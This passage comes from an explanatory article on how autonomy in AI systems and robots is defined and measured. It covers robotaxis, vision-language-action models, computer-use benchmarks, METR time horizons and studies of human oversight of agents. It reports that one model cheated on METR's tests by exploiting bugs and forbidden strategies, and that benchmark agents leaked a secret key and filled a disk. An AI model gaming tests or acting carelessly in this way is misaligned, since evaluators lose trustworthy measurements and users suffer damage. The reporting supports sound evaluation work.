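Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their measure works well when the system can't influence its environment, but when the two influence each other, observation can't always show which one produced a pattern. They therefore define a causal version for systems whose mechanism is known. For example, someone could switch the thermostat's boiler on or off by hand at 20°C. The boiler would stay as they left it, which shows that its own state determines what happens next.

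Memory also makes the measure harder to interpret. Albantakis applied it to small simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path marked with turn symbols, with 50 agents for each of three tasks. Two of the tasks required the agents to remember what the symbols meant. When the measure included four past sensor readings, agents scored about 1 bit in those two tasks and about 0 in the third. She suspects that the extra bit is memory of what the agents had sensed earlier, so it might vanish if the measure included a longer history.

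She argues that with a long enough history, the measure may detect only random noise inside the system. A robot that tossed a coin once and remembered the result would score 1 bit however long the history was. If it remembered a barrier instead, its score would drop to zero once the history included the barrier. This is a strange result for a measure of autonomy, because the robot can score higher for remembering a random event than for learning about its environment.

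Albantakis replies that memory gives a system independence from its immediate surroundings, so a measure should not discount it entirely. In practice, that means choosing a short history and stating its length. She also found that the causal version gave very different scores to agents that had evolved for the same task. If that version is right, two systems could behave identically but differ in autonomy, and tests of behaviour alone could not detect the difference.

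### Choosing one's own ends

In philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government. For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will gives itself the law it follows. Later writers often use the word for a person's capacity to decide what to live for. A delivery robot that picks the far bridge chooses how to deliver the parcels, but the company set the goal of delivering them.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden helped connect this idea with research on artificial life. In *Autonomy*, Boden (2008) calls the word a buzz-word and warns that attempts to clarify it may contradict one another. According to Albantakis, Boden distinguishes how far internal mechanisms determine a system's response, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and whether it can modify them from within. The delivery robot has internal mechanisms, but engineers built nearly all of them.

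*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) tries to measure something similar in AI systems, and includes "self-assigned objectives" among its criteria. An AI agent that writes itself a to-do list assigns itself objectives, but every item may serve its user's request. The agent would have a goal of its own only if that goal didn't derive from the request, and an observer might find such a goal hard to distinguish from a fault in the agent's training.

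On the usual view, people can meet this standard even though many of their ends come from their genes and upbringing, because an autonomous person can examine those ends and reject some of them. This is close to Boden's idea of modification from within. Porter and colleagues take no position on whether machines could have moral autonomy. That is sensible for engineering purposes, because an unattended machine can injure someone regardless of who chose its ends.

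### Four test cases

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to particular machines. The thermostat here has a gap between the temperatures at which it switches on and off. The robotaxi drives in a mapped city, and its model's weights stay fixed. When it can't work out how to pass an obstacle, it stops and a remote helper suggests a path, but the car still steers itself. If nobody answers, it stays safely parked.

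The coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. Its scaffold requests permission for each command, but the user has chosen a setting that approves every request automatically. The learning robot retrains itself each night on data from its own deliveries, but must get a person's permission before crossing a road.

| Definition | Thermostat | Robotaxi | Coding agent | Learning robot |
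|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | None | Low | Some, through its current input | High |
| Feng and colleagues | Not an AI agent | Level 4 or 5 | Designed for Level 4, close to 5 in use | Level 4 |
| SAE driving levels | Not applicable | Level 4 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| ALFUS | Simple mission, high independence | Complex mission, high independence | Complex mission, high independence | Complex mission, low independence |
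| INSYTE, intervention | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 4 or 5 | Level 1 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not an AI system | AI system | AI system | AI system with adaptiveness |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | Up to 1 bit | Depends on its memory | Depends on where the system ends | Depends on its memory |
| Choosing its own ends | No | No | No | No |

Whether the thermostat or the learning robot is more autonomous depends on the definition. Russell and Norvig measure independence from the designer, so the robot ranks higher because it learns from experience and the thermostat can't. INSYTE's intervention scale measures independence from the operator, so the thermostat ranks higher because it needs no intervention, while the robot can't cross a road alone.

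The robotaxi's level depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the passenger. The passenger is little more than an observer, so the car is near Level 5, even if the remote helper intervenes on every trip. If the helper counted as the user, the car would be at Level 4, because it contacts the helper only when it is stuck. Under the driving standard, the car is at Level 4 in either case, because it does the driving and can stop safely without advice. If the helper steered the car remotely, however, a person would be driving for that part of the trip.

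The coding agent is the clearest example of how use can differ from design. Its code contains an approval step, so someone who read only the code might conclude that a person controls every command. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) suggests assessing autonomy continuously from records of an agent's tasks, which would help here. For example, if a log shows 200 approvals, each a few milliseconds after the request, nobody read the requests before they were approved.

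The information measure is also hard to apply to the coding agent, because someone has to decide where the system ends. If the agent keeps notes in a file, the notes can add to its score when the file counts as part of the system but not when it counts as part of the environment, even though the agent works the same way in both cases.

The learning robot shows why the frequency and type of human involvement need to be measured separately. It asks permission at every road, perhaps 30 times a day, so it needs frequent intervention and is at Level 1 on INSYTE's scale. But the person only answers yes or no, which makes them an approver and puts the robot at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

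The robot's developers could remove the permission step in an afternoon. If they also left the user with only a log and an off-switch, the robot would move to Level 5 under Feng and colleagues' definition, even if it crossed roads badly. It might not rise on INSYTE's scale, because Porter and colleagues require both that developers intend a system to do its job without intervention and that it can.

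## Acting from camera images, sensors and screens

A developer may need only an afternoon to let a delivery robot cross roads without asking permission. Teaching it to cross them well using its own camera images is much harder, because a camera supplies only numbers. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no single one identifies a kerb or a cyclist. Engineers traditionally wrote one program to detect objects, another to list their positions and speeds, and a third to choose an action from that list by fixed rules. A neural network can instead learn every step from pixels to action, including how to form whatever description of the scene it needs.

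### How a network learns to act from pixels

Suppose the robot can steer left, steer right or go straight. The network's early layers combine neighbouring pixels into numbers that are high where there is an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine those numbers to detect larger patterns, and the last layer produces one number for each action. The robot takes the action with the highest number.

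In imitation learning, training adjusts the weights until the network's actions match a human driver's in the same situations. In reinforcement learning, training raises the network's output values for actions that led to more reward. Both methods adjust every layer, so if orange barriers matter for steering, the network tends to develop an internal pattern for them, even though nobody programmed it to detect them.

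Google DeepMind's DQN (2015) learned to play Atari games this way. For each joystick movement a in a situation s, it estimated Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Training moved each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just gained, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the possible next moves a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If a move gains 1 point, the best estimate for the next situation is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5. DQN used the last four screen images as input and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It needed about 38 days of play for each game, and it made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points come only after a long series of correct moves.

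Swift, a racing drone that researchers at the University of Zurich presented in 2023, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It carried its own camera and motion sensor. One network, trained on labelled pictures, found the corners of the gates, and conventional software combined these with the known layout of the track to estimate the drone's position. A second network, trained in a simulator, turned that estimate, rather than the raw images, into flight commands. The engineers had therefore chosen in advance what information the second network would receive, which made its task easier but limited the drone to tracks with known gates.

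### A vision-language-action model, step by step

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't rely on a known layout. Vision-language-action models make up for this with general knowledge of what things look like. Their developers start with a vision-language model pretrained on pictures and text, then train it to produce movements. Examples include Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

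Suppose someone tells such a robot to put a cup in the sink. The model cuts each camera picture into small squares. If the squares are 14 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 squares, and three cameras give 768. An encoder turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can process. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and the current angles of the robot's joints may too.

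The tokens then pass through layers that update each token with information from the others. This links the word "cup" to the squares that show the cup, even though nobody has supplied the cup's coordinates.

Designers can get movements out of the network in two main ways. They can divide each motor's range into steps and have the model write out a movement as it would write a sentence. With 256 steps across a range of one metre, the positions are about 4 mm apart. Alternatively, the model can start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth series of commands, much as a diffusion model turns noise into video. π0.5 writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the cup", and then generates its movements this second way.

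The model usually outputs commands for a short period rather than a single instant. If it produces 50 commands and the arm carries out 50 a second, each batch lasts one second, and then the model receives new images. Longer batches give a slow network time to compute and make the motion smoother, but the robot can't react to changes during a batch. If somebody moves the cup 0.2 seconds into the batch, the arm may keep reaching for the old position for another 0.8 seconds.

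The training data for movement come mainly from people steering robot arms through tasks while a computer records the pictures and commands. Web pictures of cups help the model recognize a cup it has never handled, but they contain no motor commands. New objects should therefore cause less trouble than new movements.

### Trials with new homes and new objects

Developers often test these models in the rooms where they collected the training data. *π0.5* (2025) set a harder test by running every experiment in places that were not in the training data. The researchers used mock homes for controlled comparisons and three real homes for the final evaluation, with chores that take several stages.

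Tests in three homes can show that the model works somewhere new, but three are too few to show how often it will. A robot that could work in only 40% of homes would still succeed in all three randomly chosen homes about 6% of the time. Shang and colleagues' simulator trials also give reason for caution, because π0.5 rarely succeeded in them before it had trained on the tasks. The simulated images and arm may have differed too much from its training data, but a buyer with a different robot would face a similar difficulty.

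*Gemini Robotics* (2025) tests three kinds of novelty separately. Of its 85 test tasks, 20% resemble the training data, 28% change how the scene looks, 28% change the wording of the instruction, and 24% require a different movement. The model did better than the systems it was compared with on all three kinds of change. It also had some success where the others failed completely, such as with instructions in a new language, though one completed attempt in twenty would count as some success. Google DeepMind's successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (October 2025), adds reasoning before movement and the transfer of motions from one type of robot to another.

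Exact success rates are available for a smaller experiment. *ROSA* (2025) adds training in which the model estimates the robot's own position from pictures. The researchers tested it on a real arm against a baseline without this training:

| Task | Baseline | ROSA |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cube into plate | 50% | 90% |
| Strawberry into unfamiliar box | 40% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar cube into unfamiliar box | 20% | 80% |
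| Strawberry into bowl, among distracting objects | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 43% | 85% |

Every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each task. If so, ROSA succeeded 34 times out of 40 and the baseline 17 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The baseline's rate also fell as more objects were new, from 50% with a new cube to 20% when the container was new as well.

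An average success rate of 85% is good for a single movement but poor for a chore that takes many. If tidying a kitchen took ten such movements and the robot could not retry, it would finish about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driving has provided far more field data than household work. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars combine cameras with laser scanners, radar and a detailed map.

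Waymo compares these miles with human driving, using a method its researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has since made an independent comparison covering 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the underlying rates.

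| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that a person would typically report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Best city | San Francisco, 90% fewer | Phoenix, 76% fewer |
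| Worst city | Los Angeles, 65% fewer | Austin, 4% more, from a small sample |

Waymo's figure depends partly on a correction for unreported injury crashes, which the company puts at 32% of the total. If Waymo made the correction by dividing the human rate by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The comparison for crashes with a serious injury or a death uses no such correction. The published figures imply about 3 of these crashes for Waymo and 58 for average drivers over the same distance. A standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the gap.

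Driverless-car companies must report scrapes that most people would ignore, so IIHS researchers judged which crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Only 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, met that standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded around 139 Waymo crashes.

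Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer crashes than average human drivers on the same city streets. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard. The size of the advantage depends on the measure. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reported a 90% reduction in injuries over a longer period.

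### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote member of staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, these staff don't watch the cars continuously or drive them, and the car can reject their advice. Median one-way delays are about 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 from abroad, so a question and answer from abroad take at least half a second. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 5.6 metres in that time. This delay is a good reason for remote staff to suggest a path and leave the steering to the car.

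In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is at most 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, which is too little to supervise most rides from start to finish but could allow one short consultation on every ride.

We don't know how often remote workers assist self-driving cars. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked Waymo, Tesla and five other companies, and all seven refused to answer. The staff's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, even though the car was able to reject advice. Tesla's remote staff have more power, since they can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

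### Closed lanes and the limits of the service area

Waymo chooses and maps the areas where its cars drive. Its crash comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city that gets much snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison therefore measures how the cars perform on streets the company considered them ready for, not on roads chosen at random.

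The cars do not work from raw input alone, because the map, prepared in advance, describes the permanent features of the road. The cameras and other sensors still have to find everything temporary, which is where the cars have recently had trouble.

Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with freeway construction zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company then suspended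 freeway service in other states too, but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked its view. A driver in that position has to remember the instruction after losing sight of the officer, just as the delivery robot at its depot has to remember the barrier.

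The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected a crash rate even if Waymo had counted freeway miles. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) notes more generally that crash statistics don't capture cars that obstruct ambulances or pass school buses. It proposes that regulators test what a car does when a situation falls outside its normal rules. The recent record supports that proposal, because a service can be much safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle a situation that most of them recognize immediately.

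### Driving from cameras alone

Tesla's robotaxis are closer to the design in which one network learns to steer directly from camera images. They use cameras but no laser scanners. If they drove as safely as Waymo's cars, that would be good evidence that a detailed map and extra sensors are unnecessary.

The public data can't settle this. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, describes eight Tesla Cybercab crashes reported to the federal road-safety regulator. Four happened in driverless service in a bounded area without freeways, all at about 8 kilometres per hour or less and with minor damage. The other four, including both that caused injuries, happened in tests with a driver at the wheel.

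A count of crashes means little without mileage. Four crashes in 100,000 miles would be 40 per million, while four in 10 million miles would be 0.4. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless miles, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate Tesla's crash rate. Even with that rate, the low speeds would make a comparison with Waymo doubtful.

### Using a computer from screenshots

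An agent can process a computer screen as an array of pixels, just as it would a camera image of a street. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure in OSWorld, a widely used test. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, sends a click or a keystroke, and gets a new screenshot. Researchers can also supply a structured list of the buttons and text on the screen, so the agent has less to identify from the image. At the end, a program inspects the computer to check whether the task is complete.

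The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of them in a corrected edition. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced them with 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must prepare an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email that changes the claim can arrive while it works. Every model received screenshots and had up to 500 steps.

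The benchmark gives two scores for the same work. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the agent's result sᵢ on task i lies between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two scores over N tasks as

Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that earns 90% of the credit on every task but finishes none scores 90 on partial credit and 0 on the binary measure. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit, 49.5% to 48.9%, but completed fewer tasks, 13.0% to 18.2%.

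When the benchmark was released in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning 54.8% partial credit. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 72.6% in partial credit, about 18 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's partial-credit score.

Astra's partial score does not determine its completion rate. Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. If Astra earned the same on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it earned 65% on them, it completed only about 22%, hardly more than Opus 4.8.

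Even two partial scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* uses an August edition and a subset of 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks but lets its agent type commands to the operating system as well as click. A score should therefore be reported with its measure, edition and scaffold.

When an agent works through commands, the benchmark also tests its visual perception less. In the original trials, GPT-5.5 received the screen as pictures but spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software. This is a sensible way to do office work, but a file already contains named columns and exact values, so an agent that reads the file doesn't have to recognize them in an image.

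The agents could handle basic clicking and coding. They failed because they dropped conditions from the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. None of the models compared by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or around $350 per completed task.

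Some mistakes also did harm beyond the task. One agent uploaded a software project that included a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job and filled the disk.

### What people still contribute

None of these systems needs a person to describe each scene as it arises, but people still contribute in other ways:

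| Field | Examples and rewards | Resets | Maps and other information | Help during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (DQN) | The game's score | Automatic | None | None |
| Drone racing (Swift) | Labelled pictures of gates and a reward for progress | Automatic in the simulator, by hand on the track | Positions of the gates | None during a race |
| Household robots | Recordings of people steering the arms | Staff put objects back between attempts | An instruction | Staff stand by and judge the result |
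| Robotaxis | Driving data, and engineers' corrections after failures | Staff recover stranded cars | A detailed map and a limited area | Remote advice, at an undisclosed rate |
| Computer use | Pretraining data, and tasks with a program that checks the result | A saved copy of the computer | A written goal and reference documents | Answers and approvals from the user, whom a program simulates in OSWorld 2.0 |

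Benchmarks reset the environment before each timed attempt, so resets receive the least attention. If an agent ruins a spreadsheet in OSWorld 2.0, it starts the next task on a fresh copy of the computer. If a robot arm drops a strawberry, the strawberry is back on the table for the next attempt. In an ordinary office or kitchen, the damage stays until somebody repairs it, so a success rate from separate attempts is weak evidence of how well the same system would work alone for a whole day.

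## How long agents work without a person

A benchmark that resets the computer after every attempt can still measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish by itself. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, expresses this difficulty as a length of time called the time horizon. Companies that run agents can also record how long an agent works before a person steps in. One figure can be hundreds of times the other, and neither shows whether the agent did only what it was asked to do.

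### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

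To find these lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, its length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. An agent then makes six attempts at each task.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

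p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b · log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task must be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The 99% horizon is about 18 seconds.

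METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. This matters a great deal for unattended work. On the invented curve, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 5 hours to complete a one-hour task 80% of the time, and about 200 hours to complete it 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even if that is right, agents are dependable only on tasks far shorter than the published 50% horizon.

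The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks were in the first group could leave the agent alone with them, but the horizon can't be used to identify them.

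### Task difficulty and running time

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent worked. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent five times as fast would finish a 16-hour task in a little over 3 hours.

An agent can run for a long time without doing a long task. If it solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could have divided up the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

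The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code may do the same job in far less time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, while much paid work involves other people and has no agreed test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when assessors judged the work as a whole.

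### The highest measurements and their limits

In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

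The reason is that the test has too few hard tasks. When METR (2026) released the current version in January, it acknowledged that the newest models already succeeded at most of the test. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, its success curve reaches 50% beyond the length of those tasks, so the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape instead of on observed failures. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is shorter. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

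OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids, rather than solving the task within its limits. The model's horizon depends on how these attempts count:

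| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding the attempts discards data from some of the most informative tasks. The interval for the estimate that excludes them runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR, quoted in R&D World, considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

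The choice between them also depends on what the number is for. Counting cheating as failure is the better rule for judging whether the agent can be left alone, because a customer who wants a working program has no use for one that merely passes the test. But 11.3 hours could understate the model's ability, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its harder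 tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it did rise outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rate of progress could therefore change even if the horizon's doubling time stayed constant.

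METR published a larger set of tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply to coding, where code either runs or fails, than to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

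### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses real-world sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which each turn could be timed. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled within about a month. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may also have trusted the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

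Claude Code's default setting makes the user approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the data don't show whether the user was following the work closely or not watching at all.

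The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Turn length is therefore an ambiguous measure of autonomy, because an agent that guessed instead of asking would have longer turns and might do worse work.

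Anthropic's second source was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

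The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. A Claude model assigned the labels, and when the researchers checked them, they found that it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. Its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right. The figure could also miss some human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records.

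All the data came from one provider, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Code is unusually easy to supervise because someone can run it before release to see whether it works. Users might give an agent less freedom in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. The contrast is weaker than it looks because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. If the agent works five times as fast, it finishes a five-hour task in an hour, not far from 42 minutes. It would also fail at about half of such tasks, so a user may be right to check on it sooner. Data from Anthropic's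 own staff support the conclusion better. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although the same model family judged the successes.

The company's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. A prompt usually led to around 10 actions by the agent, but sometimes to more than 100. Experts in the subject got about 12 actions from a prompt and novices about 5, so the length of unsupervised work depends partly on the quality of the instructions.

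Both studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions. According to the follow-up, a substantial share of activity comes from runs that a program starts and no user takes part in. The figures therefore measure how people supervise an agent when they are present, and provide little information about these other runs.

### How often research tasks need help

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that agents inside the company had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months. The task lengths are again estimates of how long a person would take.

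The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of attempted tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The September figure is instead the share of successful tasks that needed help. If agents attempt 100 tasks, finish 30 alone, finish 35 with help and fail at 35, their unaided success rate is 30%, and 54% of their successes (35 of 65) needed help.

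The type of work affected success as much as its length did. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the results can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so a task that an agent seems to have completed alone may still need human work.

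OpenAI's October figures imply that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of between two and three hours, assuming success falls with task length along a logistic curve. This 50% horizon is far below METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

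Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR timed, so the same job could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale and 16 on OpenAI's. That would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could explain. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, though, because Naam uses projections from an index of general capability rather than METR's measurements. The projections assume that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. His argument is a good reason not to use METR's hours to plan staffing, but it doesn't refute METR's claim about its own tasks, which METR never presented as typical jobs.

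### Running a business for weeks

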